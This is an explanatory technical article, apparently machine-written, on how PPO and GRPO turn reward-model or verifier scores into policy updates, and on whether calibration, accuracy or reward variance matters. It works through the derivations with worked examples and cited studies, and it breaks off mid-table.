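# How far PPO and GRPO depend on accurate reward models and verifiable rewards in language model training

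## How do PPO and GRPO turn a reward into a change in the model?

Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) and Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) are reinforcement-learning algorithms for fine-tuning large language models. The model writes responses to a set of prompts, something outside the model scores each response, and the algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring responses more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. Developers use them to train models to follow instructions and, increasingly since 2024, to improve at mathematics and programming.

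Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) introduced PPO at OpenAI in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* and tested it on simulated robots and Atari games. Between 2019 and 2022, OpenAI researchers applied it to language models, using scores from a network trained to predict human preferences. Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024), at the Chinese company DeepSeek, introduced GRPO in *DeepSeekMath*, removing one of PPO's large components to save memory. Late that year, *Tulu 3* (2024), which describes how one family of open models was made, introduced the term "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" for training on scores from automatic checks. A rule of thumb has since developed that PPO needs a well-calibrated reward model and GRPO works only where a program can check the answer. Whether the rule holds depends on where the score enters each algorithm.

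### The policy gradient

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, given the prompt and the text so far, and a sampler draws one. The probability of a whole response $y$ to a prompt $x$ is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Reinforcement-learning researchers call such a distribution over actions a policy, so the language model under training is the policy, written $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$, where $\theta$ stands for its weights. Training aims to raise the average reward $R$ of the responses that the policy gives:

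$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\big[R(x,y)\big]$$

Ordinary neural-network training would differentiate the score with respect to the weights. That route is closed here, because the score arrives as a bare number once the text is complete, and a test suite or a human rater has no derivative. The weights affect the average only through the probabilities of the responses. For a single prompt, writing the average as a sum over responses and using the identity $\nabla \pi = \pi \,\nabla \log \pi$ gives the policy-gradient formula:

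$$\nabla_\theta J = \sum_y R(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[R(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big]$$

The gradient of the log-probability is the direction in weight space that makes the response more probable, and the reward determines whether the weights move along that direction or against it, and how far (Lambert, 2026, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). Because the logarithm turns the product of token probabilities into a sum, the same reward multiplies the gradient of every token's log-probability. The algorithm cannot sum over all possible texts, so it averages over a batch of sampled ones.

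That average is noisy. If all rewards are positive, every sampled response gets a push upwards, including the bad ones, and the good ones pull ahead only because their push is larger. The standard remedy is to subtract a baseline $b$ from the reward. The subtraction leaves the expected gradient unchanged, provided that $b$ does not depend on which response the sampler drew:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[b\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big] = b \sum_y \nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = b\,\nabla_\theta \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = b\,\nabla_\theta 1 = 0$$

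The argument rests entirely on probabilities summing to one. Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015) proved the step-by-step version in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*. For a language model, this means the baseline for a token may be any function of the prompt and the tokens before it.

Subtracting a baseline from the reward can make gradient estimates less noisy. Suppose a policy has just two possible responses, A with reward 11 and B with reward 10, and a single weight that shifts probability from B to A. When A and B are equally likely, the derivative of the log-probability with respect to that weight is +0.5 for A and −0.5 for B. Without a baseline, a sample of A contributes 11 × 0.5 = 5.5 to the gradient and a sample of B contributes 10 × (−0.5) = −5. The average, 0.25, correctly favours A, but each sample is far from it. With a baseline of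 10.5, A contributes 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 and B contributes (−0.5) × (−0.5) = 0.25, so every sample equals the average.

The difference between the reward and the baseline is an estimate of the advantage, which is how much better a response or a single token was than the policy's usual behaviour at that point. Training raises the probability of the sampled tokens when the advantage is positive and lowers it when the advantage is negative. PPO and GRPO differ mainly in how they estimate the advantage.

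### Reward models, verifiers and judges

The formula takes the reward as given. For language models it usually comes from one of three sources.

A reward model is a network, normally a language model with a small extra output layer, that reads a prompt and a response and returns one number. Developers train it on comparisons, because people are poor at absolute scores. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, found in early tests that raters struggled to give consistent fine-grained numbers, and so asked them to pick the best of four texts instead. The usual way to turn comparisons into scores is the Bradley–Terry model, which supposes that the probability of preferring one response to another depends only on the difference between their scores:

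$$P(y_c \succ y_r \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $y_c$ is the response that the rater chose, $y_r$ the one that the rater rejected and $r$ the reward model's score. A lead of one point implies a 73% chance of winning the comparison, and a lead of two points 88%. Training minimises the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the choices people made, averaged over the data:

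$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big)$$

Adding the same constant to every score does not change this loss, so the comparisons do not determine where zero falls. When OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, it therefore shifted the scores so that responses written by its own labellers averaged zero (*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, 2022).

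Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) means optimising a reward model fitted to preferences in this way. Three papers developed the method, all using PPO: the 2019 work of Ziegler and colleagues on style and summaries, *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), and the InstructGPT paper. For InstructGPT, labellers ranked responses to about 33,000 prompts to train the reward model. PPO then ran on about 31,000 prompts without human labels, so the reward model's score was the only preference signal at that stage. The signal was imperfect, since the reward model predicted the choices of labellers outside its training data 69.6% of the time. The labellers who supplied the training data agreed with each other 72.6% of the time.

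A verifier checks a response against a fixed standard, such as an answer key, a suite of unit tests or a proof checker. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains the model to maximise the verifier's score. *DéjàQ* (2026) gives the usual form, in which the reward is 1 or 0 and a penalty discourages drift from a reference model. A verifier needs no preference data, but *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) points out that it reduces each response to one bit, so an almost correct derivation gets the same 0 as nonsense. RLVR specifies the reward but not the algorithm, and the *Tulu 3* runs that introduced the name used PPO.

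The third source is a judge, a language model prompted or trained to grade responses, with or without a reference answer. A typical judging prompt, which Lambert reproduces, contains a user's question, two answers, and instructions to compare them briefly, ignore their length and order, and then declare a winner or a tie. Other judges give a single response a numerical score. Judges can grade responses to tasks that no program can check, and unlike a conventional reward model, a judge can start grading without preference data of its own.

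### PPO, step by step

In each round of PPO, the training system freezes a copy of the current policy, $\pi_{\text{old}}$, and uses it to generate responses to a batch of prompts. Ziegler and colleagues used batches of 512 for summaries and 1,024 for style tasks. The reward source then scores each complete response. The training system assigns that score to the last token, and earlier tokens receive nothing from the reward source.

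Next comes the KL penalty. KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. The comparison is with a frozen reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, normally the language model as it stood before reinforcement learning. PPO for language models conventionally subtracts the penalty from the reward at every token:

$$r_t = \mathbb{1}_{t=T}\,R(x,y) \;-\; \beta \log \frac{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

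The first term is the score, which is present only at the final token $T$. The second penalizes the policy for tokens to which it now assigns a higher probability than the reference model does, and the coefficient $\beta$ scales this penalty. Ziegler and colleagues used the penalty to preserve variety in the responses and to keep the policy close to the kind of text on which the reward model's scores are valid. It was also part of the task in their style experiments, where the raters judged only style and the penalty had to keep the text coherent.

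PPO trains a separate network, called a critic or value model, to supply the baseline. The critic takes the prompt and the response so far and predicts the reward still to come, including penalties. Training minimizes the squared error between this prediction and the reward that followed, or an estimate of that reward. The critic is usually about as large as the policy, so it adds substantial memory and compute. Its initial weights also matter. The InstructGPT and *Tulu 3* teams both started the critic from a reward model's weights. In the *Tulu 3* comparison, starting from a general reward model gave the best score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, even though a verifier supplied the rewards.

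The critic's predictions and the per-token rewards combine into advantages through generalised advantage estimation. Its building block is the surprise at each token, the reward there plus the change in the critic's prediction:

$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t), \qquad \hat{A}_t = \sum_{l \ge 0} (\gamma\lambda)^l\, \delta_{t+l}$$

$V(s_t)$ is the critic's prediction from the prompt and the tokens before position $t$. The factor $\gamma$ discounts later rewards, and language-model training normally sets it to 1. The factor $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, sets how much the estimate relies on the critic. Suppose a response ends with a reward of 1, there is no KL penalty, and the critic predicted 0.5 before a certain token and 0.8 from then until the end. The surprise is 0.3 at that token and 0.2 at the last token. With $\lambda = 0$, the earlier token's advantage is 0.3, the change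 in the critic's prediction. With $\lambda = 1$, it is 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5, the final reward minus the prediction before that token.

At $\lambda = 1$ the critic is only a baseline, so its errors add noise to the gradient estimate without biasing it. At any lower value, the critic's later predictions replace part of the actual outcome, so an inaccurate critic biases the gradient. Schulman and colleagues (2015) considered bias more dangerous than noise, because averaging over more samples reduces noise but not bias. They still recommended intermediate values of $\lambda$, because accepting a little bias can greatly reduce noise.

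With the advantages in hand, PPO updates the policy. Sampling long responses is slow, so it is common to take several gradient steps on each batch; Lambert gives one to four as usual. After the first step the policy no longer matches the frozen copy that wrote the responses. PPO corrects for the mismatch with the ratio of the new probability of a token to the old one, and then clips that ratio:

$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_t\Big[\min\big(\rho_t \hat{A}_t,\; \text{clip}(\rho_t,\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\,\hat{A}_t\big)\Big], \qquad \rho_t = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

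With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, a token that had probability 0.50 stops contributing to the gradient once its probability rises above 0.60 if its advantage is positive, or falls below 0.40 if its advantage is negative. If the probability has moved in the wrong direction, the clip does not apply and the gradient can still correct it. Schulman and colleagues tested the clip on seven simulated robot tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy got 0 and the best result got 1. The average score was 0.82 with the clip and −0.39 with neither a clip nor a penalty.

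Clipping limits how much a single batch changes the policy. After the steps on a batch, the updated policy becomes the new $\pi_{\text{old}}$ and the process repeats. Clipping doesn't correct wrong advantages, so a scoring error that recurs across batches keeps pushing the policy in the same direction.

### GRPO, step by step

Shao and colleagues objected that the critic needs memory and computation comparable to a second language model. They also found it hard to train well, because it has to make a prediction at every token but the score arrives only at the last one. GRPO instead gets its baseline by sampling more responses to each prompt.

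For each prompt, the frozen policy writes a group of $G$ responses, 64 in the original experiments. The reward source scores all of them (in that first use it was a learned reward model). GRPO then subtracts the group's mean score from each response's score and divides by the group's standard deviation:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{\sigma_r}, \qquad \bar r = \frac{1}{G}\sum_j r_j, \qquad \sigma_r^2 = \frac{1}{G}\sum_j (r_j - \bar r)^2$$

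With one score per response, GRPO gives every token of response $i$ this same advantage, whereas PPO's critic can give a decisive step more credit than the filler around it. Shao and colleagues also tried a variant of GRPO that scores each reasoning step. A token's advantage is then the sum of the normalised scores of the steps that end at or after it.

The rest of the objective is close to PPO's, with the same ratio and the same clip:

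$$m_{i,t} = \min\big(\rho_{i,t}A_i,\; \text{clip}(\rho_{i,t},\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big) - \beta\,D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}), \qquad J_{\text{GRPO}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i} \frac{1}{T_i}\sum_{t \le T_i} m_{i,t}\Big]$$

Here $T_i$ is the number of tokens in response $i$, so the objective averages $m_{i,t}$ first over the tokens of each response and then over the group.

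PPO subtracts the KL penalty from the reward, so the penalty affects both the critic and the advantages. GRPO instead subtracts it directly from the objective, so its advantages depend only on the scores. Lambert observes that many developers who train on verifiable rewards now drop the penalty.

The proof above requires a baseline that does not depend on the sampled response, but the group mean includes that response's own score. Lambert shows that, for a group of $G$ responses, subtracting the full mean gives exactly $(G-1)/G$ times the result of subtracting the mean of the other responses, which is a valid baseline. The expected gradient therefore keeps its direction and shrinks slightly, by 1/64 for a group of 64. Dividing by the standard deviation departs further from the plain policy gradient and changes how much weight each prompt carries.

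In the original experiments, the policy took only one gradient step per batch. The ratio therefore equals 1 when the gradient is computed, so the clip has no effect and the update reduces to the policy-gradient formula with group-normalised rewards and a KL term. Training with this update raised the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeekMath model's score from 46.8% to 51.7% on MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, and from 82.9% to 88.2% on GSM8K.

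### A group of four responses

Suppose the prompt is "What is 17 × 24?" and the policy writes four responses. The first ends with 408, which is correct, and the others end with 398, 418 and 308. A verifier returns rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.25. The squared deviations are 0.5625 for the first response and 0.0625 for each of the others, so the variance is 0.1875 and the standard deviation is 0.433. The correct response gets an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433 = +1.73, and each wrong one gets −0.25 / 0.433 = −0.58.

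The update makes every token of the first response more probable in its context, including the multiplication steps that led to 408 and any clumsy phrasing or mistakes that happened not to spoil the answer. It makes every token of the other three less probable, including correct steps that came before the error. The four advantages sum to zero, as they do in any group. Under PPO, a well-trained critic would predict about 0.25 before the first token, since the policy solves the problem about a quarter of the time. It would then revise its prediction as the response progressed, so the token where a response went wrong could receive most of the negative advantage.

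The advantages depend on how many of the four responses are correct:

| Correct responses out of four | Mean reward | Standard deviation | Advantage of a correct response | Advantage of a wrong response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.433 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.500 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.433 | +0.58 | −1.73 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | – |

When all four responses succeed or all four fail, each score equals the mean. The formula then gives zero divided by zero, so implementations commonly add a small constant to the denominator to make the result zero. The policy learns nothing about the task from such a group, however good the verifier is. Only the KL term, if there is one, still contributes to the weight update for that prompt.

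## What does a policy gradient need from a reward, and is that calibration?

For a reward model, calibration has a narrow technical meaning: the preference probabilities implied by its scores match the rates at which people actually choose. Take all the pairs of responses whose scores differ by one point. The Bradley–Terry formula predicts that people will choose the higher-scoring response 73% of the time, and if the model is calibrated, they do. The claim that PPO needs a "well-calibrated" reward model often has something looser in view, which may be any of five properties:

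- Correct ranking: the better of two responses gets the higher score.
- Calibrated preference probabilities: score differences match preference rates, as just described.
- Scale: the gaps between scores have a suitable size relative to the KL penalty.
- Reward variance: the scores spread out the responses that the current policy is likely to write.
- Correctness at the top: the responses with the highest scores really are good.

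A reward can have some of these properties without the others. Suppose a reward model gives every response the same score, so that it predicts 50% for every comparison. *RewardUQ* (2026), an ETH Zurich comparison of reward models, counts each test comparison in both orders, because "A beats B" and "B loses to A" are the same fact. The first response listed therefore wins exactly half the time, and the model is perfectly calibrated. But every advantage is zero, so the policy learns nothing. Multiplying a calibrated model's scores by ten has the opposite effect. A gap that implied a 73% chance of winning now implies 99.995%, which ruins the calibration, but the ranking is intact and GRPO computes the same advantages as before.

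### How a scoring error reaches the gradient

Let $r$ be the score used in training, $r^*$ the score that would express what the developers want, and $e = r - r^*$ the error. For a given prompt, the error changes the expected policy gradient by

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[e(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big] = \text{Cov}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big(e(x,y),\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big)$$

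A covariance is the average of a product minus the product of the averages. The gradient of the log-probability averages to zero, which is also why baselines don't bias the policy gradient, so the covariance here equals the average of the product. An error in the reward therefore affects learning only to the extent that it covaries with the gradient of the log-probability, which gives the directions in which the policy can move.

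In the earlier example, the policy has two equally likely responses. Response A deserves a reward of 11 and response B deserves 10. The derivative of the log-probability is +0.5 for A and −0.5 for B, so the correct gradient is 0.25.

If the reward model adds 3 points to both scores, the gradient is still 0.25, because a constant has zero covariance with any variable. The constant cancels even if it differs from prompt to prompt.

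If a coin flip adds or subtracts 2 points each time the system scores a response, the expected gradient is still 0.25. But with a baseline of 10.5, each sample gives either 1.25 or −0.75, whereas without the noise every sample gave 0.25. Reducing the standard error to a tenth of the expected gradient takes 1,600 samples. Independent noise with a mean of zero therefore increases the number of samples needed but doesn't change the expected direction of learning.

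If the reward model overrates B alone by 2 points, the covariance is −0.5 and the gradient becomes −0.25. Training then raises the probability of B, the worse response, and does so more reliably with more samples.

A reward network is usually deterministic, so if it scores a text wrongly, it gives that text the same wrong score every time. These errors still behave roughly like noise if they are unrelated to any feature that many responses share, but they behave like the third case if they follow a feature the policy can learn to produce, such as length or a confident tone.

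A constant added to the reward model's scores doesn't cancel if unfinished responses get a fixed score of 0, because it then shifts only the other responses' scores. It can also fail to cancel with process reward models, which estimate after each step of a solution how likely the solution is to succeed. *Know What You Don't Know* (2025) reports that such models consistently overestimate success, especially for weaker language models and harder problems. An equal overestimate for every response to a hard problem would cancel if each response got one score. But if PPO receives a reward at every step, it adds them up, so an excess of 0.1 per step favors longer solutions by adding 1 point to a ten-step solution and 2 points to a twenty-step one.

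The covariance formula also applies to the reward itself, which explains why reward variance matters. The full policy gradient for a prompt is the covariance of the reward with the gradient of the log-probability, so its length cannot exceed the standard deviation of the reward times the typical length of the log-probability gradient. If a reward model ranks every response correctly but separates them by hundredths of a point, the plain policy gradient is a hundred times smaller than it would be with gaps of whole points, and a KL penalty of ordinary size can outweigh it.

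### What comparisons determine

Comparisons between responses don't determine the zero point of the reward scores, so a developer must either fix it by convention or interpret the scores only relative to one another, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) advises. The zero point can differ for every prompt, because each comparison is between responses to the same prompt. Bradley–Terry training therefore leaves only a constant per prompt undetermined, and the policy gradient ignores that constant, which is one reason the two work together.

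Calibration matters more for other uses of the score. A score of 3.2 does not by itself give the probability that the response is good, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) advises adding a separate calibration step before using scores to route requests or block unsafe answers. *WildReward* (2026) tested whether scores are comparable across prompts, using 948 real conversations in which the user had reacted well or badly. Reward models trained on comparisons separated the good reactions from the bad less well than a model trained on a four-level scale of user satisfaction. This result matters much less for PPO and GRPO, which compare a response with others to the same prompt, than for a developer who wants a single cut-off for acceptable responses.

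Bradley–Terry training sets a scale for reward differences, because the logistic curve converts a one-point gap into a 73% predicted chance that a rater prefers the higher-scoring response. This works only if raters sometimes disagree. If they all choose the same response in every comparison of a certain kind, the loss keeps falling as the gap grows, and the size of the gap depends on when training stops and on any penalty for large scores. Each label also records only which response won. A rater who barely prefers A and a rater who finds B dreadful give the same label, so the model can learn the strength of a preference only from how consistently people choose across similar pairs.

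### When the size of a gap matters

With a KL penalty, training maximises the expected reward minus $\beta$ times the divergence from the reference model. For one prompt, this objective can be rearranged as

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r(x,y)] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \beta \log Z(x) - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*), \qquad \pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

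where $Z(x)$ is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. A divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions agree, so the best policy is $\pi^*$. Real runs usually stop short of it, but it is where they are heading.

The reward appears in an exponent in this optimum, so a gap of 1 point between two responses multiplies their odds under the reference model by $e^{1/\beta}$. At $\beta = 0.1$ that is $e^{10}$, or about 22,000. If the reward model overstates the gap by 20%, the factor becomes $e^{12}$, or about 163,000, which is 7.4 times larger. This hardly matters when the reference model gives both responses fairly often, because the optimal policy almost never gives the worse one either way. It matters when the better response is rare under the reference model. If the better response is 100,000 times less likely than the worse one, the optimal policy gives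 it 18% of the time with the correct gap and 62% with the overstated one.

The same error looks small when measured as calibration, since a reward gap of 1 implies a preference of 73% and a gap of 1.2 implies 77%. Under Bradley–Terry, the optimal policy's odds of producing one response rather than another are the reference model's odds multiplied by the human preference odds raised to the power $1/\beta$, here the tenth power. This exponent amplifies a modest error in the preference rate.

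The overall scale of the reward affects PPO, but a developer can compensate by adjusting $\beta$. The optimal policy depends on $r$ and $\beta$ only through their ratio $r/\beta$, so doubling every score has the same effect as halving $\beta$. If a reward model exaggerates all gaps between scores by the same factor, a larger $\beta$ corrects for it, and developers can find that value through the usual practice of trying several, without measuring calibration. But no value of $\beta$ can correct a reward model that exaggerates some gaps and understates others.

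Before each update, GRPO divides the scores by the group's standard deviation. This cancels any common factor in the scores but doesn't change the size of the KL penalty, which GRPO subtracts separately. *f-GRPO and Beyond* (2026) shows that, for unclipped GRPO with very large groups, each round moves the policy towards the reference model's probabilities multiplied by $e^{a/\beta}$, where $a$ is the standardised reward under the current policy. Vojnovic and Yun (2025), in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?*, describe the same effect as a change in the penalty. Dividing the reward by its standard deviation $\sigma$ is like keeping the raw reward and using a KL coefficient of $\beta\sigma$, so the penalty is weakest, relative to the raw reward, where the scores are closest together.

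This means that errors in the scale of the rewards don't affect GRPO, but also that GRPO can't use the scale when it is calibrated. Suppose four responses score 2.00, 2.01, 1.99 and 2.00. Their advantages are 0, +1.41, −1.41 and 0. Scores of 2, 7, −3 and 2 give the same advantages, so GRPO updates the policy equally strongly in both cases. If the reward model is calibrated, people would prefer the best response to the worst 50.5% of the time in the first group and almost always in the second.

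Uneven distortions of the reward still change the advantages. Scores of 0, 1 and 2 give the middle response an advantage of zero. If the reward model inflates the top score to 4, the middle response's advantage falls to −0.39 and training starts to make that response less likely, even though the ranking is the same. Some later algorithms use only the ranks.

There is some experimental evidence that the model that ranks responses most accurately may not have the most accurate reward gaps between them. In *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences*, Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues (2025) added labels stating which of two preferences was stronger. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which inverts the formula for $\pi^*$ so that the policy serves as the reward model. One way of sampling the labels produced the model that picked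 the preferred response most accurately, about eight percentage points above the nearest baseline. Another, which showed the model strong preferences more often, produced a less accurate model, but that model's reward gaps tracked preference strength most closely and it wrote better responses. The preference strengths came from other language models' scores, and DPO is not a policy-gradient method, so the result applies to PPO only by analogy.

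### Errors on the responses that training favours

The covariance weights each response by its probability under the current policy. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, worked out what this implies for individual errors. They analysed a simplified policy with a single prompt and exact gradients. When the responses share no features, the score that the policy assigns to a response before normalising, its logit, grows at the rate

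$$\frac{d}{dt}\,\text{logit}(y) = \pi(y)\,\big(r(y) - \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r]\big)$$

that is, its probability times its advantage.

An error is therefore mostly harmless if the wrong score is still below the policy's average. Training makes such a response less likely whether it scores slightly or far below average, and the policy loses little unless that response was the best one. Errors on very improbable responses also matter little at first. Errors do more harm when they give an above-average score to a bad response that the policy can readily produce. Training can converge on that response if it outscores the best one, and may still stall on it for a long time if its score is above average but below the best.

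Because of this stalling, training can be slower with an accurate reward than with an inaccurate one. In one simulation, the best response earned 1, a mediocre but more probable response earned 0.8, and everything else earned −1. With these true scores, the policy first concentrated its probability on the mediocre response and stayed there. When Shang and colleagues wrongly scored the mediocre response −1, the policy moved directly to the best one. They proved that the difference in training time grows without limit as the initial probability of the best response falls.

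They saw a similar effect with GRPO on a real model, the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3, which had to satisfy two constraints in each response. When one constraint was much easier for the model at the start, giving half a point for each satisfied constraint could lead it to learn only the easy one, while rewarding only full success taught both, even though partial credit is arguably more informative. When both constraints were about equally easy, either reward tended to work, and in some runs with constraints of unequal difficulty, partial credit did better.

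Rare errors stay harmless only for a limited amount of training. The guarantee of Shang and colleagues requires the initial probability of the misjudged responses to be exponentially small in the length of training, so it covers a longer run only if those responses are far rarer. The formula for $\pi^*$ shows what can happen in the end. Suppose all responses to a prompt are equally good, but the reward model overrates one kind by 1 point, and the reference model writes that kind once in a thousand times. At $\beta = 0.1$, the optimal policy writes it 96% of the time. On a test set of pairs drawn from the reference model, about 2 in 1,000 comparisons would involve such a response, and the reward model would predict that it is preferred 73% of the time when the true rate is 50%. The average calibration error would rise by about 0.0005, which is too small to notice.

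### How well calibrated are current reward models?

The standard measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). It groups predictions into bins by predicted probability and averages the distance between prediction and outcome:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\big|\,\text{observed rate in } B_m - \text{mean prediction in } B_m\,\big|$$

*RewardUQ* measured expected calibration error (ECE) for reward models built on language models of 0.6 to 32 billion parameters and trained on three preference datasets. On RewardBench, a common test of reward models, the error was typically below 0.10, or ten percentage points. The smaller models made most of their predictions close to 50%, and were slightly overconfident in predictions further from 50%. These errors are probably lower than those of reward models in general, because the ETH team chose its training settings partly by requiring an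 ECE of at most 0.05 on validation data.

Errors of a few percentage points are about the size of the gap between 73% and 77%, which multiplied the odds by 7.4 at $\beta = 0.1$. How much of the error matters for PPO depends on whether it is uniform, because a choice of $\beta$ can absorb a uniform error of scale. *WildReward* comes closer to measuring the part that matters. It first uses half of the test data to fit a slope and an offset that turn score gaps into probabilities, and the slope absorbs any uniform error of scale. On the other half, an ECE of 2.8% remained for *WildReward*'s own model and 8.8% for ArmoRM, a widely used reward model.

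Some published calibration errors are much higher, but they concern absolute quality, which a policy gradient does not need. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) reports ECE for sorting responses into bad, normal and good tiers. On RewardBench, the error was 26.7% for an untuned 32-billion-parameter language model, 10.6% after training it to predict a distribution over quality ratings, and 5.2% after a further stage of tuning. According to *Judging with Confidence* (2025), language-model judges asked to state how likely people are to prefer a response remain far off even when they reason first or average several answers, but training on the actual spread of human preferences improves them considerably.

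*Calibrated Preference Learning* (Thies, Bengs and colleagues, 2026) provides the broadest comparison, covering the Bradley–Terry models on the RewardBench 2 leaderboard. Each prompt in that benchmark comes with four responses, one of them correct. Thies and colleagues converted the four scores into probabilities of being the best response and computed the ECE over ten bins. Better-calibrated models tended to be more accurate, and the ranking by ECE agreed strongly, though not perfectly, with the ranking by leaderboard score. The agreement was closest for safety and for spotting off-topic answers, and weakest for mathematics and for following precise instructions. Thies and colleagues suggest that in the last two, one small slip makes a whole response wrong, so confidence predicts correctness less well.

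The paper computes each probability as a response's score divided by the sum of the four scores. This matches Bradley–Terry only if "score" means the exponential of the reward model's output. If the scores were raw outputs, adding the same constant to all four would change the probabilities, even though comparisons don't determine that constant.

The results from Thies and colleagues and the ETH team show that calibration and accuracy are usually correlated on a fixed set of responses. Neither team trained a policy with the reward models it measured, so their results don't show whether a better-calibrated reward model produces a better language model. Even accuracy is only loosely related to improvement after training. Shang and colleagues found that the correlation between the two stayed below 0.4 across 13 reward models.

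## Does a more accurate reward model train a better model?

Developers usually compare reward models by accuracy, the share of response pairs that a model ranks in the same order as people do. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) cites experiments in which reward models of similar accuracy produced policies of markedly different quality. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) attributed part of this difference to reward variance, which accuracy does not measure.

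### Reward variance and the speed of learning

For a given prompt, the reward variance is half the average squared gap between the scores of two responses drawn independently from the policy:

$$\text{Var}_{y \sim \pi}[r(x,y)] = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{y,\,y' \sim \pi}\big[(r(x,y) - r(x,y'))^2\big]$$

Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, while variance depends only on the gaps between them, weighted by how often the current policy generates the two responses.

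Razin and colleagues proved a lower bound on how long training takes. Let $t_\gamma$ be the time until the expected reward on some prompt has risen by $\gamma$. Then

$$t_\gamma \;\ge\; C \cdot \Big(\mathbb{E}_{x}\,\text{Var}_{y \sim \pi_0}[r(x,y)]\Big)^{-1/3}$$

where $\pi_0$ is the initial policy and $C$ depends on $\gamma$, the KL coefficient, the maximum response length and the network. The bound holds whether one tracks the reward model's score or the true reward. If the variance is 1,000 times smaller, the guaranteed minimum time is ten times longer. For a simplified "tabular" policy, in which every response has its own adjustable logit, the minimum grows faster, with the inverse square root of the variance.

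The covariance formula implies that a low variance makes the gradient small. Razin and colleagues also showed that the higher derivatives of the objective shrink along with the gradient, which keeps the gradient from growing quickly once training begins. The weights therefore stay in a flat region for a long time.

A second theorem, for tabular policies, compares two extreme reward models. Suppose a prompt has 1,000 possible responses. One reward model ranks them all correctly, but its scores are so close together that training can take arbitrarily long. The other gives one good response a score of 1 and the rest scores near zero, in reverse order of quality. It correctly ranks only pairs that include that good response, which are at most 999 of the 499,500 pairs, so its accuracy is at most 0.2%. Yet training with it raises the true reward in a time roughly inversely proportional to the initial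 probability of that response.

The inaccurate reward model in this construction works because it identifies a good response, which is all that training needs here. Nearly all its mistakes are in ranking responses that the policy will soon stop producing. Razin and colleagues show that some reward models lead to fast learning and others to slow learning at almost any level of accuracy, but they don't conclude that accuracy is bad.

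Accuracy is a better guide for best-of-N sampling, in which a system draws N responses and keeps the one with the highest score. The choice depends only on how the reward model ranks the responses, so a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal.

Multiplying all the scores by a constant raises the variance but doesn't help much. It also multiplies the noise in the gradients that the algorithm estimates from samples, and it didn't change the results in preliminary experiments. This may be partly because the experiments used Adam, which divides each update by a running estimate of the gradient's size and so cancels most of a uniform rescaling.

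### Testing the theory on Pythia

To test the theory, Razin and colleagues used ArmoRM's scores as a measurable stand-in for the "true" reward. The policy was Pythia-2.8B, an open language model, after supervised fine-tuning on example instructions. The prompts came from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset.

They trained five reward models on different mixtures of on-policy and off-policy response pairs. The initial policy generated the on-policy pairs, while the off-policy pairs came from UltraFeedback and were generated by other language models. ArmoRM labelled both kinds. They made a sixth reward model by multiplying ArmoRM's scores by 0.001 on half of the prompts, which preserves every ranking but removes most of the signal on those prompts.

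| Reward used in training | Reward variance | On-policy accuracy | Off-policy accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on 100% on-policy pairs | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% on-policy | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% on-policy | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
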